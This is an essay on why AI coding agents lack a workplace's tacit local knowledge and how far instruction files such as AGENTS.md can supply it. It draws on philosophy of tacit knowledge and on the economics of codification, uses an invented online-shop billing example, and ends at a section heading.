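# Tacit local knowledge and the limits of instructing AI agents in writing

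## Instruction files and the local knowledge agents lack

An instruction file is a plain text file that describes how an AI agent should work in one setting, usually a single codebase. The agent's software loads the file before the work begins. Developers write these files because agents have a lot of general knowledge but very little local knowledge, such as which command runs the tests or which old feature a customer still depends on. The question of how much local knowledge can be put into writing is older than AI. Philosophers have argued over whether words can capture a skill, and workplace researchers have compared manuals with the work they describe.

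### What an agent has to work with

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions the model requests. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call, sometimes after asking a person for permission, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop continues until the model returns a message that the task is complete. A developer can give an agent a bug report and later receive a pull request, which is a proposed code change that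 awaits review. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in mid-2026, and 68% did so daily.

An agent draws partly on parametric memory, which is what the model retains from training. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, a paper from Yahoo, points out that models train largely on open-source code and so learn its common conventions and idioms. A company's own naming rules, deployment procedures and past decisions are mostly absent. Bakal argues that more training on public text cannot supply them because they were never public.

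The agent also has its context, the text the model can see at a given moment: the task, any instruction file, the files it has opened and the record of its steps so far. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, lists maximum context lengths of 200,000 and one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A million tokens is enough for several long novels, but everything else in the context takes some of the model's attention away from the task.

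An agent can use tools to add to its context as it works, by searching the code, reading the version history, running the program and looking at the errors. Plenty of local knowledge can be recovered this way, and nobody needs to write down where the billing code is if a search will find it. But tools can retrieve only what someone has recorded in a place the agent can access. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small team at OpenAI built entirely through agents, and concludes that whatever an agent cannot access in context "effectively doesn't exist". Its examples are online documents, chat threads and people's heads. A company can connect its documents and chat archive to the agent, but the agent still can't access what people know and haven't recorded.

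Zarzycki (2026) observes in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* that human contributors learn a project's norms through review, including which commands to run, what a pull request must contain and when a change counts as done. Agents often start a task without that history. Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, and each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, so a correction from one session is missing from the next unless a person or the agent writes it down. Claude Code saves notes from users' corrections and loads an index of them in later sessions, but those notes stay on one machine and have most of the weaknesses of text that people write.

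Lopopolo and Bakal both compare the agent to a newly hired engineer. The comparison fits at first, but an agent that depends on written guidance starts over as a newcomer every time. A human engineer breaks things, hears why, sits through meetings, and by the third month needs far less explaining.

Agents lack local knowledge, which holds in one workplace, codebase or team but can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people use it without having stated it. Robbes and colleagues describe the goal of instruction files as encoding the tacit knowledge an agent needs, which assumes that such knowledge can be written down.

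### The file and how it loads

Here is a short instruction file for an invented online shop.

```
# AGENTS.md

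## Project
Online shop: catalogue, checkout, billing.
Billing code is in services/billing.

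## Commands
- Install: npm install
- Test: npm test (must pass before you open a pull request)

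## Conventions
- Ask before adding a dependency.
- Remove deprecated code when you come across it.
- Keep each pull request to one change.
```

Several coding tools share an open format whose files are named AGENTS.md; Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md. Both use Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. The format has no required fields, according to its website, and real files vary a great deal. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a 21-line file from a bioinformatics library and mentions another file with 329 lines in 74 sections. Among the popular projects that Zarzycki examined, the median set of instructions was 818 words long.

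The harness inserts this text, so the agent does not have to look for it. According to *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, OpenAI's agent Codex reads the files before doing any work. It combines the files it finds from the project's top folder down to the folder where it will work. Text from folders nearer the working folder comes later and takes precedence, and by default Codex stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB. A team can therefore keep general rules in the top folder and special ones beside the code they concern. Claude Code likewise loads the files in and above its starting folder at launch, but loads those in lower folders only when it works on something there. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, describes the same on-demand loading in Mistral Vibe and OpenCode.

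Once loaded, the file is more text in the context. Anthropic calls it "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. To block an action outright, a team has to use a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output. Anthropic also advises keeping each file under 200 lines, saying that longer files use up context and reduce adherence.

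Anthropic advises developers to write down "what you'd otherwise re-explain". They should add a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, when a review catches something the agent should have known, when they retype a correction from the last session, or when a new teammate would need the same information. The AGENTS.md site similarly suggests including "anything you'd tell a new teammate". This advice is sensible, but it assumes that developers can put what they know into words for a teammate, and that they would. Three of Anthropic's four occasions also arise only after somebody has had to correct the agent.

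Teams whose instructions don't fit in one file can use skills, which are packages of instructions that load when a task needs them. They can also do what Lopopolo's team did and keep an AGENTS.md of roughly 100 lines that points to a folder of documents the agent reads on demand.

### How widely developers use them

The practice is recent, and Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, date the formal definition of such files to August 2025. AGENTS.md began as OpenAI's format for Codex, and Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, stresses that other toolmakers adopted it without being required to. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after it.

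Zarzycki's census covers 22,854 popular public repositories (project folders with their history) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The projects were in thirteen programming languages, and each had at least 1,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity, and recent activity in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder. The share was 23.2% in the least popular tier and 59.6% among the 89 projects with the most stars. By language, it ranged from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript.

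The share of projects with instruction files depends on which projects a study samples and which files it counts. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 repositories where agents had already submitted pull requests and looked for four formats of instruction file. They found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, counted configuration files as well as guidance, and found agent files in 48.2% of projects created after late August 2025 and 12.3% of older ones.

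All of these figures describe code on GitHub that researchers could inspect, so they leave out private company code. Bakal expects the gap in local knowledge to be widest in that private code, since open-source developers tend to write documentation for strangers and companies often do not.

### An invented example: the deprecated status code

The following task is invented, as is the shop whose instruction file appears above. The shop's billing software gives every invoice a status code. One of these, `MANUAL_SETTLED`, dates from the years when clerks settled some invoices by hand. A comment in the code marks it as deprecated, meaning due to be retired. A developer asks an agent to remove it. The agent searches the repository and finds nothing that still assigns this status to an invoice, and a written convention favours removing deprecated code. The deletion looks safe by general programming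 standards, but the agent lacks six pieces of local knowledge.

1. The test command. `npm test` skips the billing tests and reports success. To run them, one has to start a test database and type `make ledger-check`. Everyone on the billing team does this without thinking about it.
2. The old invoices. Some 40,000 invoices in the live database, which the agent cannot see, still carry the code. The software has to read them whenever a customer asks for a refund or an auditor asks for a copy. No document says so, though an old support ticket records what happened the last time somebody tried the same clean-up.
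3. The release freeze. Nobody may release billing changes while the accountants close the quarter. The dates shift every time, and the finance department announces them in a chat channel.
4. The reviewer's sense of what is acceptable. One senior engineer reviews all billing changes. She waves some large clean-ups through and sends small ones back, and her colleagues have learned to predict which. When they ask for her rule, she answers that it depends on what else the change touches.
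5. The person who really decides. On paper, the head of engineering approves changes to invoice data. In practice a long-serving accountant does, and an objection from him ends the matter. Writing this down would embarrass them both, so nobody does.
6. The exception that has not yet occurred. Next year the shop will buy a smaller rival whose imported invoices use `MANUAL_SETTLED` in a different sense. Nobody at the shop has any inkling of this when the agent starts work.

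### Four questions about a missing piece of knowledge

A line in the instruction file will help with any of these only if someone can state the knowledge, someone does state it, the statement is still true when the agent reads it, and the agent applies it to the case at hand. Losses compound across these four stages. If, to use made-up numbers, nine in ten of the needed facts survived each stage, only about two-thirds would survive all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). It is also hard to tell from the outcome alone which stage failed. If the agent deletes the status code and the old invoices become unreadable, the warning may never have been written, or the agent may have failed to apply it. Each stage calls for different remedies and different evidence.

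The test command can be stated in one line. The reviewer's judgement is a harder case, since she may be unable to state her rule or may not have one. Arguments about the limits of language bear on whether such knowledge can be stated, as do attempts to draw knowledge out of experts by interviewing or watching them. The lack of a document does not show that knowledge cannot be stated, since nobody wrote down the fact about the old invoices either, and it would fit in a sentence.

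People may not write down local knowledge even when they could. The accountant's real authority is easy to describe, but describing it in writing would hurt the writer. The people who know about the old invoices may not be reluctant at all, and have simply never thought to mention them. Evidence on whether people will write such things down has to come from workplaces, from what people leave out and who gains or loses by writing. An experiment can't test this if a researcher supplies the missing fact, because nobody in the workplace has to decide whether to state it.

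Written instructions can become outdated. A line giving the dates of the release freeze may be right in March and wrong in June. The team could instead tell the agent to check the finance channel. That instruction would stay true for longer, but it would help only an agent with access to the channel. To learn how often instructions become outdated, researchers need to compare the history of the files with the history of the code over months or years.

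An agent may overlook a correct line in an instruction file, or follow it literally where it does not fit. A broad rule, such as asking the billing team before deleting anything that stored records use, might even cover the rival's invoices next year, but only if the agent recognises that the rule applies to them. Controlled runs can measure whether the agent applies a line. The same model attempts the same task several times with the line and several times without it, because a single run can succeed or fail by luck. A newer model may treat the same line differently, so the results apply only to the model tested.

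## Philosophical arguments that some knowledge cannot be put into words

Philosophers have given several reasons why people might be unable to state something they know. Michael Polanyi based his argument on how people recognise things, Gilbert Ryle on what it takes to apply a rule, and Ludwig Wittgenstein on the fact that people can follow the same rule in more than one way. All three had in mind human readers, who differ from trained language models.

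### Polanyi: from clues to a whole

Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, based *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells the example of the police Identikit, which lets a witness convey a face by choosing from a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines. The witness still cannot describe how they match each drawing to their memory.

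Polanyi argues that a person attends *from* clues *to* the whole those clues form. Someone driving in a nail feels the hammer press on their palm but attends to the nail. These feelings guide the blow only while they stay in the background. Similarly, a pianist who starts to think about finger movements falters. If Polanyi is right, even a complete list of the clues would not give a reader the skill, because the reader would still have to learn to put them together.

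The pianist's trouble, though, is a limit on attention, not on what can be written down. A teacher can pencil the fingering above the notes, and the pianist can study it the day before. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that Polanyi's slogan could mean either that people cannot tell everything at any one time or that they can never tell everything. The senior engineer in the billing example may be unable to say what she is looking for while she reviews a change, but able to say a lot afterwards about why she sent it back.

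Polanyi also held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because even the plainest statement depends on someone understanding it. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, complains that this mystifies the simple point that marks on paper mean nothing until someone interprets them. Collins's point applies equally to every instruction file, so it is not an objection to any particular one.

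Polanyi argued that research depends on tacit knowledge too, drawing on a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can search for an answer, since they either have it already or wouldn't recognise it on finding it. He answered that a researcher has an inkling of the answer without being able to state it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied in 1976 that a problem needs only a test for proposed solutions and some way of generating candidates. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. We can say exactly what would count as a counterexample without knowing whether one exists.

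AI systems have since applied Simon's reply. In AlphaProof Nexus, language models edit mathematical proofs and a proof checker tests every edit. Its strongest agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Chuma and colleagues think this supports only half of Simon's claim, because he expected rules of thumb that people could write down to guide the search, whereas these systems rely on learned weights that nobody can read off. Even so, a team that cannot describe how to do a job well can sometimes write a test for whether someone has done it. The online shop could write a test that opens all 40,000 old invoices, but it can only find out whether the reviewer approves by asking her.

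### Ryle's regress

In his lecture "Knowing How and Knowing That" (1945) and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then carrying it out.

1. Suppose that a person can act intelligently only by first consulting a rule for acting well.
2. Consulting a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. They may pick an irrelevant rule, or misjudge what it requires in the case at hand.
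3. By step 1, then, consulting the rule intelligently requires first consulting another rule, about which rules to pick and how to apply them.
4. The same is true of that rule, and of the one after it, without end.
5. Nobody could complete such a series, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false, and at some point a person must apply a rule well without consulting another.

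Ryle imagined a good chess player who tells a weak opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly, because he does not see when each one applies. An AI agent with a flawless instruction file could likewise fail to see when each instruction applies.

Ryle denied only that acting intelligently could consist entirely of consulting rules. A real beginner would probably still gain something from maxims, and the argument leaves open that someone could describe what the good player does. Ryle wrote that "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," because he thought people work out the rules of an activity by studying those who are already good at it.

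### Wittgenstein on following a rule

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000 but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that he is continuing in the same way. The teacher's examples all fit both what the teacher meant and what the pupil did. If the teacher explained further, the pupil could interpret those words in an unexpected way too.

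Collins notes that a person told to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding a 2 might write 82, 822, 8222, and he concludes that rules "can never contain all the rules for their own application". He argues that tacit knowledge fills the gap. Thornton thinks Collins has misread Wittgenstein, who also wrote that he gives the other person every explanation he could give himself, so the teacher is not holding anything back. Someone could conceivably doubt what a stop sign means, but that does not show that regular drivers are in any doubt.

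On Collins's account, a written instruction always leaves out something its author relies on, while on Thornton's, "no billing releases during the freeze" can be complete if its readers have the right training. Both accept that the words work only if writer and reader share a practice. For example, the shop's own file includes the line "Remove deprecated code when you come across it." The billing team may take "deprecated" to cover only code that no stored record uses, while an agent takes it to cover anything with a deprecation comment. Both readings are consistent, and nothing in the line favours either.

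### The intellectualist reply

In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a version of the view that Ryle had attacked, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. Part of their case is that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical form as "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle", which plainly reports that she knows a fact. They concluded that Hannah knows how to ride if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride.

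But Hannah could watch a cyclist, know that this way of riding would work for her too, and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson answer that people can have the same fact in mind under different modes of presentation. A man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire, without realising that they are his own, has a belief about himself that will not make him try to put the fire out. To know how to ride, Hannah must have the fact in mind under a *practical* mode of presentation, one that goes with being disposed to act in certain ways.

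They also replied to the regress argument. Someone who knows that turning the knob will open the door usually opens the door without first putting the fact into words. If that counts as consulting the fact, consulting is not a separate action that one can do well or badly, and step 2 fails.

Even if know-how is knowledge of facts, it may not be possible to pass it on in writing. Hannah may be able to identify her way of riding only by doing it and saying "like this". Even if she described it fully, a reader could believe every word without grasping the fact in the practical way that riding requires, and would still fall off. The test command in the billing example is easy to pass on in writing because the agent can already run commands and lacks only the name of this one.

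### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, based on what keeps people from stating it. He adds that most real skills contain all three.

Collins writes that relational tacit knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Or nobody may have noticed that a detail matters. The laser builders Collins studied, for example, copied a short wire without knowing why it had to be short. People can make any piece of relational knowledge explicit, "at least a bit at a time". Collins and Thorne (2026) add in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that people keep acquiring more of it as they try new things. A team that wrote down all its current relational knowledge could therefore have more to write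 down within months.

Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the limits of human bodies and brains. The standard case is balancing on a bicycle, for which Polanyi gave a formula. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to the square of the speed v divided by that angle:

r ∝ v² / α

No cyclist can work this out in time. A robot with faster reactions might, and Collins suggests that even a person might on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple slowly. He therefore counts the knowledge as explicable in principle, since the obstacle is only human limits. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects this account as merely quantitative, meaning that it treats the problem as having too much to write down or compute. The paper argues that the obstacle is structural, so better recording tools and faster computers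 would never remove it. This claim is hard to believe for balancing, given the formula, but more plausible for recognising faces.

Collective tacit knowledge is what people can learn only by living among others. Collins's example, quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, is cycling in traffic. A rider has to make eye contact with drivers in just the right way, which differs between Amsterdam and Delhi. Collins also discusses an android in *Star Trek* that learns a dance after seeing it once and then improvises. He accepts that a machine might learn the dance this way, but not that it could improvise, because whether a new step looks inventive or foolish depends on the fashion, the partner and the place. Collins and Thorne draw the same contrast between a salute, which is one fixed movement, and a greeting, which has to vary with the occasion because repeating the same one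 in the wrong setting can seem like a joke or an insult.

Collins thinks people cannot write such knowledge down because a rule does not settle its own exceptions and the group keeps changing its standards. He says only that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", and allows that some genius may explain social life tomorrow. Readers of the book tend to state the claim more strongly. The physician Stephen Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, takes Collins to have shown that collective knowledge can never become wholly explicit. Commoncog reports that Collins calls this impossible, and disagrees that it is.

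Collins uses the word "explicit" in four senses, which matters when applying these verdicts to instruction files. People can make knowledge explicit by explaining it at greater length, by transforming the message into another physical form, by building a machine that does the task, or by giving a scientific explanation. A longer explanation helps the author of an instruction file most directly. A robot that learned to ride a bicycle by trial and error would make cycling explicit in the third sense, but its builders might still be unable to explain in writing how to ride.

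### Objections to the classification

Thornton's main objection is that Collins analyses tasks rather than knowledge. A skilled typist types without thinking about where the keys are, a beginner hunts for each one, and a machine types without knowing anything. Collins says that a skill becomes less tacit once a machine can perform it. Thornton calls this "action at a distance", because building a machine somewhere else changes nothing in the typist's head. The objection seems right, and it applies to AI agents too, since a model's success at a task is no evidence that the people who used to do it can now explain it. Collins had already conceded some unease about this. He treats knowledge as a kind of stuff that passes between people but also holds that only people know anything, and he has not found a satisfactory way to reconcile the two.

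Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a fully social account of how people come to understand one another can explain everything that Collins attributes to collective tacit knowledge. On this view, people learn from each other, but no single body of knowledge belongs to the group. If that is correct, the reviewer's colleagues may each have a slightly different idea of what she will accept, and there is no one shared standard to record in a file.

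Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on relational knowledge because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is, though Collins finds this kind of knowledge the least interesting. A secret, for example, is tacit only in relation to particular people and circumstances, since the insiders could recite it word for word.

Henry applied the classification to his own evidence. He and his colleagues filmed visits to the doctor, then played the recordings back to patients and doctors and asked for their thoughts. Most of what people mentioned was relational, in that they had not noticed it at the time. One patient said that her doctor was much kinder than the last one. That judgement draws on collective standards of how doctors ought to behave, and she stated it without difficulty. Henry argues that no formula would predict such judgements in general.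 People can therefore often report collective knowledge case by case, even when they cannot state a general rule.

### Sorting the billing example

Collins's kinds fit some of the six items in the billing example better than others.

| Item | Likeliest kind | Where one could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The test command | Relational | The team types it from habit, which looks somatic, but anyone on the team could recite it |
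| The old invoices | Relational | If nobody at the shop remembers them, this is a fact in the records and no one's knowledge |
| The release freeze | None, since finance announces it in writing | It is tacit for an agent that has no access to the channel |
| The reviewer's sense of what is acceptable | Collective | It could be somatic, or a rule she has never spelled out |
| The person who really decides | Relational, as an open secret | Knowing when and how to approach the accountant is collective |
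| The exception that has not yet occurred | None, since nobody knows of it | Recognising the case when it arrives may take collective knowledge |

The reviewer is the hardest to classify, and her own answer, that it depends on what else the change touches, fits all three possibilities. If she follows a rule that she has never put into words, a colleague might find it by comparing the clean-ups she accepted with those she sent back, and she would probably recognise it. If she relies on trained perception, as people do when they recognise faces, a model might learn to predict her decisions, or even generate a description of a pattern that she cannot describe herself. If she applies a standard that belongs to the team, predictions based on last year's reviews would start to fail after a serious outage or a change of staff.

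The other items can be put into words for the file, except the case that nobody has foreseen. The arguments of Polanyi, Ryle and Wittgenstein apply mainly to that case and to the reviewer's judgement.

### What the regress shows about a trained model

Ryle's regress stops wherever a reader can act without consulting another rule. People reach that point through training and habit, and a language model reaches it through its weights. A model that reads "run the tests before you open a pull request" does not need a second instruction on how to read it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) contrasts older symbolic systems, which look up rules in a knowledge base, with neural networks, whose weights determine how they process an input.

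Any computer stops the regress somewhere, because its circuits carry out an instruction without looking up another. What matters is how much the reader of an instruction can do without further instructions. The expert systems of the 1980s ran on rules that programmers got by interviewing specialists. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, says that these systems failed wherever people would have known that breaking a rule was legitimate. Today's models have learned how millions of people write and program, so they can do much more with a short instruction.

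The regress shows that for any written instruction, there could be a reader who gets it wrong. This does not mean that some reader would get every instruction wrong, just as the fact that every key fails in some lock does not mean that there is a lock no key opens. An instruction works only if the reader is competent to apply it, and a model may be competent to apply one instruction but not another.

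Wittgenstein's example of the pupil suggests where written instructions are likely to fail. A model trained on public code tends to follow instructions as most programmers would, so a line such as "keep each pull request to one change" needs no explanation if the team means what most projects mean by it. If the team counts a bug fix and the renaming it requires as a single change, one more sentence is enough to explain that. The risk is greatest where the team's practice differs from common practice and its members have stopped noticing the difference. The author of the instruction file then sees nothing to explain, and the agent follows common practice without hesitation.

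### Whether models learn collective tacit knowledge from text

Collins argues that learning from the internet is not the same as socialisation, the process by which people come to belong to a group. A child first learns in a small and trusted circle what things are called and what it is to tell the truth. School and professional training build on that. A language model starts with writing from every group at once, with nothing to show which groups deserve trust. Developers then correct it with human ratings, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He nonetheless thinks such models come nearer to socialisation than any earlier AI, and that machines able to follow speech and recognise objects might one day be truly socialised.

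The later paper by Collins and Thorne applies the argument to expert groups. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They thought it was competently written but decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style was wrong, and the line of attack was past its "sell-by date". Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements largely by talking in small closed groups, where no language model is present.

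Yet the physicists supplied seven of the eight reasons on the list, putting them into words when Collins asked. By his own definitions, much of the list is therefore relational tacit knowledge. The physicists did not say how much weight each reason should carry, or how much self-citation is too much.

Collins and Thorne also tested AI models and people on a version of the Monty Hall puzzle set after an apocalypse. In the standard puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, one with a car in it and two with goats. The host then opens another box to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching doubles the chance of getting the car from one third to two thirds. In April 2025 they asked 20 models whether the contestant in their version should switch, and all 20 answers were yes. Fourteen people replied. The researchers set aside four of them, and the other ten all considered that a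 survivor might prefer the goat.

The contrast, though striking, is weak evidence about collective tacit knowledge. The replies the researchers discarded included two that gave answers without reasons, so only people who had explained themselves remained. Knowing the value of a goat after an apocalypse is also general common sense, not something a closed group teaches. The models are now more than a year and a half old. Collins and Thorne expect newer ones to pass because people will have discussed the puzzle in writing, and they would attribute that success to the written discussion. This makes their account difficult to refute with any published puzzle.

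Collins and Thorne's broader claim, that models fail on any kind of question that nobody has discussed in writing, is false as it stands. Chuma and colleagues describe how a mathematician working with an AI model in July 2026 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a long-open problem in algebra. Collins and Thorne make an exception for fields with fixed and agreed procedures, which may include mathematics but clearly do not include a billing team's sense of what is acceptable. *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge*, a follow-up by Collins, Thorne and colleagues (2026), sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and traces them to one main cause, where the models get their information.

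Budding argues the opposite, that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, but she uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of the term. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if one internal mechanism produces all the behaviour that the rule describes. He thought that neural networks could not meet this condition, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding replies that similar representations are enough. She cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model's answers to differently worded prompts changed to match, which suggests a common mechanism behind them. She calls the evidence preliminary, and it concerns a fact that anyone can look up. It supports the view that a model can act on something without stating it, but does not show that a model has picked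 up the standards of a group whose conversations it had no access to, so Budding and Collins could both be right.

A more direct challenge to Collins comes from his own earlier work. He has long held that people can learn a great deal about a practice only by immersing themselves in its language. Collins never worked as a physicist, but after decades of conversation with gravitational-wave researchers, he twice passed a test in which he had to answer questions as one of them would. If talk alone can take an outsider that far, then a model's main obstacle is its lack of access to the right talk, not its lack of a body or hands-on experience. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of speech. On that view, a company's chat archive holds some of the talk that they say models miss. They also imagine placing a model inside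 an expert community to learn as Collins did, but warn that it would still lack what he lacked, a general apprenticeship in physics before the specialist one.

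## Why people leave sayable knowledge unwritten

Most of the local knowledge in the billing example would fit in a sentence or two, yet nobody at the shop has written it down. Economists explain this by the time and effort writing takes, rather than by the limits of language. People write things down when they expect the benefit to outweigh that effort.

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. They complained that other writers assumed knowledge could not be written down just because nobody had done so. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, cites a literature review which found that some authors call knowledge tacit because it is hard to put into words, and others only because nobody has put it into words yet.

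### Codebooks, in use and displaced

Cowan and colleagues argue that codification, putting knowledge into a written form that others can use, depends on a codebook. Kimble quotes their description of the codebook as an "authorized dictionary" in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. It is a set of terms and rules that lets a reader decode a message, and it need not be an actual book. Its authority comes from someone in charge or from common consent.

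Cowan and colleagues then sort knowledge into what people have already articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what they cannot articulate at all. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting", since nobody can choose whether to codify it. People do have that choice with the second kind, which covers two situations. Either no codebook exists, or the group knows its codebook so well that members no longer consult it, which Cowan and colleagues call a displaced codebook. Scientists in a heavily codified field, for example, may mention its basic texts only when they disagree or when somebody's memory fails. A visitor sees skilled people working without documents and concludes that they rely on tacit knowledge. Cowan and colleagues think many studies of tacit knowledge made this mistake.

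The shop's test command may be an example of this. The program `make` runs commands listed in a file, so `ledger-check` is already written down in the repository, even if the billing team hasn't opened that file for years. Kimble points out that codifying knowledge takes much less work where a codebook already exists. Without one, a group has to develop the concepts and agree on the words before it can write anything, which takes the most work when its members disagree.

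Disagreement can also prompt someone to write a codebook. People who agree about what they are doing have no reason to spell it out. If they quarrel, someone with authority may settle the matter by issuing rules. If nobody has that authority, Cowan and colleagues expect the group to rely on the personal judgement of a "guru". The senior engineer who reviews billing changes has a similar role. Her colleagues would probably get a written rule only if two of them quarrelled over a rejected change and the head of engineering had to step in.

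Cowan and colleagues have not shown that people could write down most tacit knowledge, and it is unclear how much so-called tacit knowledge is displaced or merely uncodified. They called for case studies by researchers who would join the groups they studied, but five years later Bartholomaei found little applied work of any kind. A displaced codebook is also hard to rule out, because an observer who fails to find one may not have looked for long enough. Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007), in *The "codification debate" revisited*, wrote that the economists' debate "seems to have reached an impasse".

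### Duguid's objection

Paul Duguid, who studies information and organisations, objected in 2005 that people have to be able to read the codebook too. In Kimble's account of the argument, a message could include instructions for its own use, but the reader would need either the message itself or a codebook to understand them. A codebook that explains itself is circular, and one that relies on a second codebook leads to a third and a fourth. This is close to Ryle's regress, and it also stops only when the reader can do something without instructions.

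Cowan and colleagues had conceded much of this. They accepted that a reader may need specialised knowledge to use a codebook, that some of this knowledge may be tacit, and that a text clear to one person may be incomprehensible to another. A text can still be good enough for a particular reader.

The effort of writing a line therefore depends on who will read it, and a team's private shorthand takes more explaining than the common vocabulary of programming. Kimble notes that such shorthand can also set a group apart from outsiders, and that anyone keeping a glossary of it would be "chasing a moving target".

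### Knowledge that is true only for now

Some knowledge is easy to state but goes out of date before anyone can use the statement. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek based an argument against central planning on this problem. He distinguished scientific knowledge of general rules from "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, another knows of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies, and a shipper makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers have empty space.

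The shipper in Hayek's example could easily name the ships, but knowledge like this is scattered among many people and keeps changing. A planning board that gathers it as statistics must also lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

That person still needs some information from elsewhere, which Hayek thought prices could supply. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users economise. Most of them know only that tin has become scarcer, and they don't need to know why.

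The dates of the release freeze are this kind of knowledge. Instead of listing them in the instruction file, the shop could have finance turn on a switch when a freeze begins and have the release script check it. The agent would then not need to know how accountants close a quarter. Hayek was writing about whole economies, and a small company can gather its local knowledge far more easily than a government can. But even a small company's circumstances change after someone has written them down. The agent can get current knowledge of the code itself by reading today's version.

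### Information that is costly to move

Even knowledge that stays true can be expensive to pass on. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defines the stickiness of information as the cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel* describes tacit information as a subset of sticky information. Plain facts can also be sticky when there are very many of them, when the recipient lacks the background to use them, or when their owner charges for access. Von Hippel cites David Teece's study of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on know-how accounted for 2% to 59% of total project costs, with an average of 19%.

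He also describes his research with Marcie Tyre on 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers' work shifted between the factory and their laboratory, two to three hours away by car, about twice per problem on average and up to seven times. No single fact they needed from the factory was very hard to move. But they could not tell which facts they needed until they had worked on the problem there, and moving everything in advance would have meant moving almost the entire factory environment. A physicist made a similar point to Collins about copying a gravitational-wave detector. The copy might fail if the original builder forgot to mention that his technician always weighed down the glued sensors with a copy of *Physical Review*.

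Someone writing an instruction file can write down each fact in a minute, but doesn't know which of several thousand facts a future task will need.

Von Hippel expects people to put the most effort into making information easy to pass on when they will have to pass it on often. If *n* problems need the same information, the total incentive to make it easy to pass on is *n* times as large as for a single problem. Makers of custom chips, for instance, built the limits of their manufacturing process into design software because every customer's designer needed them. They left the part of the design that depended on a customer's own requirements to that customer, because those requirements mattered for only one chip. By the same reasoning, people are likely to fill instruction files with commands and conventions that apply to most tasks, and to leave out a fact about one group of old invoices.

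### When the person who knows has reason to keep quiet

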